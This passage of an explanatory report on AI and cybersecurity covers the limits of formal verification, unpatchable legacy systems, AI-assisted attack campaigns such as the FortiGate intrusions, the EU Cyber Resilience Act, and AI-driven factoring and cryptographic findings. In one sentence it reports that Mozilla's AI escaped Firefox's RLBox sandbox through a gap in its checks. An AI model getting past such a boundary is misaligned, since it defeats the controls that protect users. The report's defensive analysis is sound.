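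Schock's German article *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the proofs took four weeks. To test the method, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. However, the work covers only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

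Galois, which calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", wants to make such work routine. Its programme starts with benchmarks that measure how well AI systems write proofs. Galois then plans to use AI to combine today's separate verification tools into one system, and to apply that system to critical software, including the software that runs AI models.

### Could proofs end the contest?

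That description is nearly right for a proven property. A correct proof that a program never writes outside its buffers will still hold when attackers have better models, unlike a search that finds no flaws. In the toy model of searching, the proof reduces the number of such flaws to zero, so the attacker's skill at finding them no longer matters. But attackers can still look for flaws in whatever the proof doesn't cover.

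**Wrong specifications.** The copying function meets its full specification and can still cause a break-in. Suppose a website uses it to store user names in an eight-byte buffer, and a stranger registers as "sysadmin2". The function drops the last character, so the site treats the stranger as "sysadmin". The proof is valid, but the specification should have required the function to reject names that are too long.

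AI makes this problem more pressing, because a model can write the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a database that runs on several machines. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of Etcd's method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications by leading models were almost always grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on matching the real program.

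A specification can also be empty because it assumes something impossible. In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Likewise, a model could "prove" the copying function safe for buffers that hold fewer than zero bytes, which cannot exist.

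A checker can't detect this, so a person who understands the program's purpose has to read the specification. DeepMind's test with old bugs is also worth copying. If a proof still succeeds after someone puts a serious flaw into the code, the specification is too weak.

**Missing specifications.** Many flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with a program's implicit rules, which automated tools rarely detect. The proofs that the 123 libraries do not crash would not rule out these bugs. For example, a web shop can show one customer another's orders without crashing, and a proof could help only if someone had written down who may see which order.

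**Compilers and hardware.** A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully. The developers of one C compiler, CompCert, proved that theirs does, but most programmers use compilers that have bugs. Anthropic and DeepMind avoid the problem by proving properties of the compiled program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but warns that the remaining assumptions about the processor and the operating system are still large. Keles adds that even seL4 and CompCert have had bugs, and that people should say which properties of a program they have proved instead of calling the whole program verified.

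A program that has been proved correct can still be vulnerable through the software it relies on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib written and proved in Lean. Across 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the zlib code itself, according to jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). They did find a buffer overflow in the *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. This is strong evidence for the proof, but it also shows the proof's limits, because an attacker could exploit an overflow in any part of the program.

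A program can meet an ordinary specification and still leak a secret through its running time. For example, a password check that compares letters one by one and stops at the first wrong letter always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when the first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find each letter in turn. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion. Cryptographers therefore write code that takes the same time whatever the secret is. A proof can cover this property only if the specification and the model of the processor include timing.

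A proof applies to one version of a program. If a proof takes four weeks and a new Firefox comes out every two, proofs written from scratch for each version would always be at least two releases behind. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a better system, used by Signal, that reruns the proofs at every code change and reports an error if one breaks. Small changes usually leave most of a proof intact, and AI agents can repair the rest. If the program's intended behaviour changes, a person still has to revise the specification.

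Proving software correct doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to an impostor, and a program that accepts valid credentials will also accept them from a thief, as happened at Binance. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists recent incidents in which the code worked as written. In one, thieves took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO after compromising a single outside service that approved the project's messages.

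Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, sees these incidents as an argument for specifications. Writing a specification means listing everyone and everything the system trusts, and that list might have led somebody to ask why one service could approve $292 million on its own. But a company could get much of this benefit from a careful written list, without a proof.

### Proving a few boundaries first

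Supporters of verification mostly accept these limits and don't propose to prove everything. Weston wants security teams to identify the boundaries that matter most and prove those, and Galois likewise focuses on critical components. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk place to start, as long as there is a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. Verifying even one 200,000-line program by hand would have taken about 460 person-years at seL4's rate.

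Boundaries between programs can let a small amount of proven code limit the damage from a large amount of unproven code. If a microkernel reliably keeps programs apart, a flaw in a photo viewer doesn't expose a password manager. A proven boundary also doesn't depend on flaws being rare.

RLBox seems a good candidate for proof. Mozilla's AI escaped this Firefox barrier through a gap in its checks. A specification could require that no value from an outside library reach the rest of the browser without a complete check, and a proof would then have to cover every route. Another candidate is the unsafe blocks in Rust programs, which account for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in published Rust code, according to Lean, though they usually make up a small part of a program. A Google team is building Anneal, a tool that lets developers write the safety conditions for such blocks next to the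 code and prove that the code meets them.

A proof is more useful when people can say clearly what the code should do. Cryptography suits verification because a published standard defines the right answer and rarely changes. Access control is harder because every company has its own rules and exceptions. Keles compares user-facing software to a car seat, which is hard to specify because comfort has no formula, whereas an engine has precise requirements. A company with a web shop could therefore use verified cryptography and a parser proven not to crash, prove that customers see only their own orders, and keep testing the shop's pages as usual.

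## Old systems and organisations that cannot change quickly

A verified parser protects only the organisations that can install it. Many hospitals, utilities and government offices depend on machines whose software nobody can update, let alone rewrite in Rust or prove correct. Other organisations could update their software but lack the staff or don't expect an attack.

### Why a fix may never arrive

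Suppose that in 2004 a water company installed a controller that opens valves and sets a pump's speed. The controller carries out any command it receives, because its designers assumed that only the control room could send one. In 2026, somebody finds a flaw in its software.

The owner of an old system may depend on its manufacturer for a security fix, and that manufacturer may no longer exist. Murphy and Stone describe the response to Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But many industrial control systems and firewalls also contained the library, and their owners had to wait weeks while each manufacturer rebuilt and tested its own product. Some owners never got a fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

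Another company could take over the repairs if it had the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. If the source code is lost, only the compiled file is left. AI models are good at analysing compiled files, so they may help repair some of these programs, but somebody would still have to test the repaired version on a real pump.

Testing is a bigger obstacle where a mistake could kill someone. If a hospital puts a new operating system on a machine that measures out drugs, it has to check that the doses are still right, and the change may need new safety approval. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), a paper for the US medical regulator, concludes that patching probably can't reduce the risks of old devices enough, because the technology is outdated and newer software is often incompatible with it.

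Some equipment can't be shut down for long enough to work on it. If a pump supplies a town and has no spare, the company may have only a few hours a year for the work. Air traffic control has a similar problem on a much larger scale. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US government's auditors, describes decades of trouble with ageing control systems, as parts and expertise were running out while air traffic grew.

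### How much old technology is in use

The Rotherham hospital trust in England has moved about 98% of its Windows computers to Windows 11, according to TechRadar's *NHS devices diagnosed with compatibility issues*. The trust can't upgrade the other 2% until suppliers make their equipment compatible. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so these machines now depend on paid extended support or on security measures outside the machines themselves. The hospital's technicians can do little about this, because specialist clinical software may run only on a particular old version of Windows or Java, as NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 8* warns.

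Intruders have already used old equipment to get into power companies' systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports in *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025) that hackers linked to the Chinese state have been breaking into US power utilities, telecommunications networks and transport systems since at least 2021. They used unpatched systems, poorly secured routers and devices whose makers put connectivity before security. A utility can replace a router much more easily than a turbine, so it can remove some of this risk without replacing its oldest machinery.

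Governments have published the most detailed figures on old systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to replace, then picked the 11 worst of the 69 named. One of the 11, at the Environmental Protection Agency, is 51 years old and runs on hardware that its manufacturers no longer support. It has known flaws that the agency can't fix without replacing the system, and the agency plans to finish replacing it in December 2028.

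| Where | What officials found |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies, July 2025 | The 11 worst systems were 23 to 60 years old. Four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security flaws |
| UK public sector, figure given in February 2026 | 28% of systems were legacy technology |
| UK government departments, March 2024 | 228 legacy systems, 28% of them "red-rated" for likely and serious problems |

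A system's age alone is a poor guide to the danger. The youngest of the 11 systems on GAO's list is no longer supported by its makers, while the oldest still is. The two US Treasury systems, aged 51 and 59, also have supported hardware and software, but they use programming languages that fewer and fewer people know.

The British figures are less precise than they look. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* warns that the government doesn't know how vulnerable the 228 systems are. The red ratings come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes*. Murray (2026), a minister, gave the 28% figure for the whole public sector in an answer to Parliament, *Government Departments*, and added that the responsible ministry has no central record of every department's plans for its riskiest systems.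 The government intended to start collecting better data in autumn 2026, according to the UK government's *Understanding our digital systems*.

Nobody has a full count for medical devices either. An adviser at the US regulator said the information is scattered among hospitals, clinics and patients' homes, according to RAPS's *Legacy devices report highlights need for data*. The security company runZero found unsupported operating systems, mostly Windows 10, on 42% of the computers in the healthcare networks it measured, SecurityBrief UK reports. That figure probably overstates the long-term problem, because many of those computers are ordinary office machines that a hospital can upgrade when it has the money.

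### Safe because nobody bothered

Murphy and Stone argue that most organisations were never well defended, and that they escaped serious attacks because attacking them wasn't profitable. They call an organisation *trailing-edge* if it relies on old software, employs few security staff and installs fixes slowly. A few large technology companies spend heavily on security and can respond when attackers improve. Murphy and Stone think that whether AI favours attack or defence matters less for everyone else, because these organisations do little to keep up with attackers.

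A criminal who wants money will attack if the average takings exceed the cost of trying. If *p* is the chance of success, *G* the takings from a success and *c* the cost of the attempt, the attack pays when

p · G > c

The table uses the example of a dental practice that would pay $5,000 to get its files back. The other numbers are invented to illustrate how the decision changes.

| Situation | Cost of the attempt | Chance of success | Average takings | Average profit |
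|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, weak defences | $2,000 | 10% | $500 | –$1,500 |
| AI agent, weak defences | $100 | 10% | $500 | $400 |
| AI agent, basic defences | $100 | 1% | $50 | –$50 |
| Cheaper AI agent, basic defences | $20 | 1% | $50 | $30 |

In the first row, the practice is safe without doing anything. In the second, it becomes a target, though its computers and data have not changed. In the third, basic measures such as prompt updates and two-factor logins make attacking it unprofitable again, but only until attacks get even cheaper.

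Murphy and Stone argue that AI reduces the labour, skill and risk involved in an attack. AI can run much of an attack without supervision, so one criminal can attack many targets at once, and people with little training can take part. Attacks also become harder to trace, because investigators often identify criminals by their working hours, habits and reused code. When criminals are less likely to go to prison, more targets become worth attacking.

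AI will help defenders too, but Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to benefit late. Code-review tools work in much the same way for every customer, but tools that keep an inventory or monitor a network have to fit each company's mix of machines. Someone also has to install, connect and pay to run them.

Equifax, a US company that keeps credit records, illustrates how slowly organisations with old systems can change. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. Within days Equifax thought it had finished updating its systems, but it had missed one old application. Attackers entered through it in May, and the company took more than ten weeks to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and compile an accurate inventory of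 its systems, but it had done neither.

The Equifax breach is better evidence for the argument's claim about slow change than for its claim about attackers' costs. US authorities blamed the Chinese military for the theft, and a state that wants 148 million credit records will pay skilled people to steal them. A fall in the price of attacks would newly expose smaller organisations instead.

### What British organisations do

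Murphy and Stone used a 2025 British government survey to show how common weak defences are. The technology ministry (DSIT) has since published a newer edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 businesses.

| Share of UK businesses with | All, 2025 edition | All, 2026 edition | Medium-sized, 2026 | Large, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
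| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 19% | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| A list of critical assets | – | 29% | 59% | 70% |

Two-factor logins have clearly spread. Policies to install updates within two weeks have become only slightly more common, and DSIT doesn't list that rise among the year's significant changes. Two weeks is also a long time if attacks begin within hours, and an organisation can have an update policy and still fail to install the updates, as Equifax did.

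A large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines rely on old software that would fail Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic security. Failing may be the accurate result for such a firm, but it also means the firm gets no credit for isolating those machines well.

### Who is being attacked

The clearest test of Murphy and Stone's argument so far is an attack campaign that began in January 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found the attackers' plans, tools and stolen data on a publicly accessible server.

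The attackers scanned the internet for firewalls whose management pages were open to outsiders, then tried common passwords. Amazon did not see them exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. They copied passwords and a description of the network behind the firewall from each captured device. They used commercial AI services to write tools and plan their next steps. In several organisations, they stole the complete database of employees' logins. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before encrypting files for ransom.

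Amazon rated the attackers' own skill as low to medium and thinks such a campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The victims had little in common except an exposed page and a weak password. When the attackers met patched services or closed ports, they usually failed and moved on to easier targets, so basic defences were enough to make a target unattractive, as in the third row of the dental practice's table.

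But these attackers used models from early 2026 and, according to their notes, could not adapt when a plan failed. A current model might have found another way in. Current models might also do better than those used in the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn.

DSIT's survey gives less support. In it, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of the smallest. The overall share was 43%, the same as in the previous edition, and the share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Large firms probably notice more of the attacks they suffer, so the gap between sizes may be smaller than it looks. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, before the FortiGate campaign and Claude Mythos Preview. They show that no wave of attacks had reached small British firms by then, which counts against predictions of one in 2025,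 but they provide little evidence about 2026.

In a 2026 poll of 551 healthcare professionals by the security company RunSafe, 24% reported attacks that affected medical devices in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*. The figure doesn't show how many of these attacks used AI, and RunSafe sells protection for medical devices.

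Rich targets haven't become safer. The Binance thieves spent five months on one company because billions of dollars justified the effort. AI seems to be adding low-effort, indiscriminate attacks to laborious ones like this, and the FortiGate case shows that this has started. How much of the increase falls on small organisations is still unknown. The next British survey will be the first to cover most of 2026, if it keeps to the same schedule.

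### Protecting a machine that nobody can patch

The water company can't fix its pump controller, but it can limit what can connect to it. The simplest measure is to take the controller off the internet, which stops every attacker who finds targets by scanning. This would also have defeated the FortiGate campaign, for which Amazon's first recommendation is to take the firewalls' management pages off the internet. But an engineer who looks after twelve pumping stations from home would then have to drive to each one, or the company would have to build a protected remote connection, which attackers would then target.

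Isolation goes further by separating the machine from most of the company's network. A hospital can let an old scanner connect only to its image archive. An intruder on a receptionist's computer then can't reach the scanner, but one who takes over the archive may be able to, because the connection that carries the images has to stay open. If data only needs to leave the machine, special hardware can make it physically impossible for data to enter, but this also prevents anyone from controlling the machine remotely.

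Hospitals find isolation difficult. Pennic (2026), in *HIMSS Survey*, reports that 62% of the health leaders surveyed saw their inability to protect devices they can't patch as a critical or significant limitation. Poor knowledge of which devices they own came next, at 56%, and a hospital can't isolate a device it doesn't know about. Elisity, which co-published the survey, sells network separation and so had an interest in the results.

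Where the control room has to send commands, the company can put a gateway in front of the controller that understands those commands and passes on only the safe ones. Its rules might look like this:

| Command | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Report the water pressure | Passes it on |
| Set the pump to 55% speed | Passes it on if it comes from the control room |
| Set the pump to 100% speed | Blocks it, because normal operation stays between 30% and 70% |
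| Load a new program | Blocks it unless an engineer at the station has turned a key |

An attacker who takes over the control room's computer can still send permitted commands, and switching the pump between 30% and 70% every few seconds could damage the pipes. Limiting changes to one every five minutes would prevent that. But the rules can also do harm. During a large fire the town may need the pump at full speed, so somebody must be able to override the gateway quickly, and an attacker will look for the override. Writing good rules therefore takes someone who knows the pump and someone who knows computers, and a small utility may employ neither.

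A small organisation can rely on a cloud provider to keep its office software secure. Murphy and Stone note that cloud services get fixes much faster than programs that customers run themselves, because the provider installs them. A dental practice with no technician would probably be safer with a well-run online booking system than with its own server. This doesn't help with equipment that has to be on site, such as the water pump.

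Outsourcing also means that one failure can affect many customers. Amazon found groups of compromised FortiGate firewalls that appeared to belong to managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers. According to DSIT, 44% of the smallest businesses use an outside security provider, but only 12% formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

The NCSC goes beyond these workarounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Whitehouse told organisations to replace technology that no longer gets updates or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. Priorities matter because replacement is slow. In June 2019 GAO named the ten federal systems that most needed replacing, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three.

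Replacement can also fail outright. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to replace its health records system since 2001 and abandoned three attempts over planning, cost and delay. It began a fourth in 2017, then paused it in 2023, after five medical centres had switched, because clinicians and patients were unhappy with the new system. An old system due for replacement still needs isolation and monitoring, since nobody can be sure when the new one will arrive.

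### Who bears the cost of a flaw

Easterly thinks all this effort treats a symptom, because the United States has "a software quality problem" rather than a cybersecurity problem. Buyers can't tell whether a program is secure, so makers compete on price, features and speed to market. Customers pay for the damage that flaws cause. An industry then sells antivirus programs, firewalls and monitoring to protect against defects that makers could have avoided.

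There is good evidence that incentives affect security. Microsoft overhauled its security after the worms of the early 2000s under pressure from companies and policymakers, according to Healey's history in Lawfare. But better information for buyers may not be enough. One medium-sized wholesale or retail firm told DSIT's interviewers that it had bought a new customer database that didn't support two-factor logins, even though an employee had pointed this out beforehand.

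Easterly's claim that most intrusions succeed because of well-known, preventable product defects is harder to support. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Mick Leach of the security company Abnormal AI, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, replied that better code won't solve the biggest problem, people. The FortiGate campaign used no software flaw. However, a firewall that lets a stranger log in to its management page with one weak password is poorly designed, even if its code contains no mistakes. If the maker had required a second factor, the attackers' method would have failed on all 600 devices. Counting such design choices as defects makes Easterly's claim more plausible, but it still doesn't account for intrusions in which an impostor deceives an employee.

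Easterly called in November 2025 for a liability regime that would shift responsibility to the makers of insecure products, according to FIA's *Easterly* (2025). Murphy and Stone would put legal pressure on the organisations that use the software, by letting people sue a company that loses their data if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would set a minimum standard for those precautions. They also suggest subsidised security audits for small organisations, which may not know the law or have much to lose in court.

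The flaw that attackers exploited at Equifax was in free software whose developers had already published a fix, so a rule that made software makers pay would not have applied to Equifax, which failed to install the fix. Equifax paid its victims at least $380 million, or about $2.60 for each person whose records were stolen. In other cases the victims get nothing. WannaCry, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted British hospitals, but earned its creators only about $250,000. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used two months earlier. An organisation that weighed only its own losses might reasonably have postponed the update, while its patients or customers carried much of the risk.

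Murphy and Stone also argue against waiting for an attack before modernising. If many companies wait, they will all look for security specialists in the same few months, and there are already too few specialists. Even with enough of them, modernising a large organisation takes years, during which the attacks continue.

Banks have supervisors who can press them to act sooner. In a joint statement on advanced AI, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told British financial firms that their investment decisions should take into account that unsupported systems are more exposed. The statement only brings together existing expectations, so its effect depends on how strictly the regulators enforce them.

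### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for nearly all digital products sold in the EU, from baby monitors and smartwatches to computer programs, though not web services. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and the rest take effect on 11 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* now requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They may describe flaws that nobody can fix yet, so a national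 team may delay passing one on if sharing it would be dangerous.

Small manufacturers complain mainly about the burden. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reviewed the law for a French free-software site two days after the reporting rules began. Manufacturers had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields on the reporting website, which accepted no attachments. The EU had not yet published any of the technical standards on how to comply with the rules due in 2027. The law partly eases this burden by exempting small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, although they still have to report.

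Open-source developers had a more basic objection. After the first proposal in 2022, many feared that the law would make volunteers legally responsible for programs they gave away. The law applies to commercial activity, and the final text of 2024 and guidance from July 2026 exempt individual contributors and projects that don't make money from their software. The law also created the role of *steward*, which carries lighter duties and no fines, for foundations, associations and companies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use.

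Fermigier considers this a real but fragile improvement. In the English text, a steward must be someone "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that also sells a product. In the French text, the steward only has to be other than the manufacturer of the same product. Both versions are legally valid. The guidance is more permissive than either and lets a company act as manufacturer of its paid edition and steward of the free one, but it isn't binding and the Commission can change it.

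The law also leaves open who will pay maintainers. If attackers exploit a library inside a commercial product, the manufacturer has to report it, provided the product can run the faulty code. That gives manufacturers a reason to care about the libraries they use, but it doesn't oblige them to fund the volunteers who would have to write the fix.

The law will change little at first for equipment already in service. The reporting duty covers products sold before it began, but reporting a flaw doesn't fix it, and a manufacturer that closed in 2015 can't supply a fix. The rules will make a difference to the water company when it buys its next controller. If it buys one in 2028 and keeps it as long as the last one, the rules that take effect in 2027 will still affect the town's water supply around 2050.

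## What it costs to replace a stack, and when to do it

Programs and encryption methods don't wear out as the water company's controller eventually will, so their owners have to decide when to stop defending the old version and pay for a new one. A *stack* is the hardware, programs and protocols that together run a service. New code is only part of the cost of replacing a stack, and AI lowers some parts of that cost much more than others.

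### Six kinds of cost

Suppose a company can replace the twenty-year-old system that handles its orders for $10 million. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Cost | Amount | What it pays for | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $4 million | Writing the new code and connecting it to other systems | A lot |
| Testing | $2 million | Checking that the new system does what staff and customers relied on | Partly, since a person still has to decide what is right |
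| Running both systems | $1.5 million | Two sets of servers and licences, and copying data between them | Little |
| Retraining | $1 million | Courses, and slower work while staff learn | Little |
| New flaws | $1 million | Repairing mistakes that the change introduces, and the damage they do first | Unclear, since AI both finds flaws and writes them |
| Downtime | $0.5 million | Orders lost during the switch | Little |

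If AI cut the engineering cost by 40% and changed nothing else, the whole project would become only 16% cheaper. Replacing the system in stages makes each switch smaller, which reduces downtime and makes new flaws easier to trace, but the company pays for two systems for longer.

### A weakness that no patch can fix

The best official figures on replacement are for cryptography. Public-key cryptography has two main uses. *Key establishment* lets two computers agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening. *Digital signatures* show who made a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. The White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2024) says that almost every cyber defence depends on public-key cryptography.

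RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233. Finding those primes from 3,233 takes longer, and for products with hundreds of digits, no practical method is publicly known. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common choice, relies on a different mathematical problem.

If a program implements RSA wrongly, its developers can fix the code and keep the algorithm. But if somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, every RSA program would become insecure, including any proved correct. Longer keys might help for a while, but developers would eventually have to switch to a different algorithm.

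An organisation can still change one use at a time, for example by moving its website's connections to a new method this year and its software signatures next year. The main difficulty is that both ends of a connection have to support the new method. OMB warns that a system that has migrated may be unable to set up an encrypted connection with one that hasn't, and that many systems then send nothing. One old machine can therefore delay migration for every system that communicates with it.

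### The factoring records of September 2026

Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with the RSA numbers, a series of published challenges. The record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since February 2020. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Lu, who works at Cognition, used the company's AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

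Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key has a security level of 74 bits, which means that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every possible 74-bit key. Each further bit of security doubles the work. With the best publicly known method, the work of factoring a number N grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The table applies this formula to larger keys.

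| RSA key | Security level | Work compared with RSA-260 |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | 74 bits | 1 |
| 896 bits | 75 bits | 2.6 times |
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits | about 80 times |
| 2,048 bits | 110 bits | about 90 billion times |
| 3,072 bits | 132 bits | about 300 million billion times |

Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record. Keys of 2,048 bits remain far out of reach with this method. The two records came from better engineering, and defenders can adapt to stay ahead of that by using longer keys. However, the table holds only if nobody finds a better method, and a mathematical discovery could change every row at once.

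### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced discoveries of the mathematical kind. The companies gave few details.

| Question | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models | Which models |
| When? | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
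| What is weak? | The underlying mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet | Which algorithms and key lengths |
| How bad is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public | Whether the attacks weaken the algorithms or break them, and what an attack would cost |
| Are the replacements affected? | NIST's post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses | – |

The companies had told the US government first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its instructions, listed in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), include making an inventory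 of public-key algorithms and deciding what to do about equipment that can't be patched.

British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Richard Horne of the NCSC asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

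Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak, but the evidence below does not identify them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, and the agency would be unlikely to do so if it knew of a practical attack on keys of that length.

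Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement to mean that AI is not close to completely breaking any modern form of cryptography. That may be right today, but both companies have brought their migration deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They would have little reason to hurry if they expected the attacks to remain impractical for a decade. The two companies also made their discoveries separately within months, so a third laboratory, possibly in a hostile state, could do the same.

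### Weaknesses in the replacements

Five days earlier, cryptographers had published their view of another set of results from Anthropic, on the post-quantum standards themselves. The companies say the two sets are unrelated, but news of both came out within a week and many people confused them.

The main new standards are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The grids have a repeating structure, which makes the standards efficient but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Anthropic found an attack on such structured lattices that would run on a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built.

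*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, concludes that the attack is far slower against the actual standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, than older attacks, which are already impractical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack matters because its running time grows slowly as the repeating blocks get larger. Both standards keep the block size fixed and add more blocks for extra security, so the attack doesn't benefit from that slow growth. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but can't say whether that will make the standards easier to break.

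Otto reports that Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, but NIST (2026) remains confident in them. CIRG advises organisations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the old methods than to carry out this attack on the new ones.

HAWK, a newer signature method that was still a candidate for standardisation, did worse. In July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). No system in everyday use relied on HAWK, so the discovery did not harm the public. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms, unless AI undermines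 all the hard problems on which public-key cryptography depends.

### Running old and new methods together

A company that can't be sure of either the old or the new method can use both at once. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget director's instructions to federal agencies, sets out how this *hybrid key exchange* works in TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that protects web connections:

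1. The browser sends the server two public values, one for an elliptic-curve method such as X25519 and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server sends back its half of each exchange.
3. Each side can now calculate two shared secrets, *s₁* from the elliptic curve and *s₂* from ML-KEM. It joins them and puts the result through a mixing function to get the key for the session:

K = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂)

An eavesdropper who breaks the elliptic curve learns *s₁* but still can't calculate K without *s₂*. Breaking only the other method reveals *s₂* but not *s₁*, so an attacker has to break both. Hybrid signatures work similarly. The sender signs the same data with two algorithms, and the receiver accepts it only if both signatures are valid.

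Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh their drawbacks. Hybrids require more code, more data in each connection and a second change later to remove the old half. CIRG views them more favourably, perhaps because it was writing after the lattice results. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST has confirmed that products with hybrid key exchange can get government approval.

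But if a quantum computer or the undisclosed weakness breaks elliptic curves, this hybrid depends on ML-KEM alone. Combining two post-quantum methods from different branches of mathematics would give longer-lasting protection. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. For signatures, SLH-DSA is already available as an alternative that doesn't use lattices, but its signatures can take up tens of kilobytes, which is a burden for small devices.

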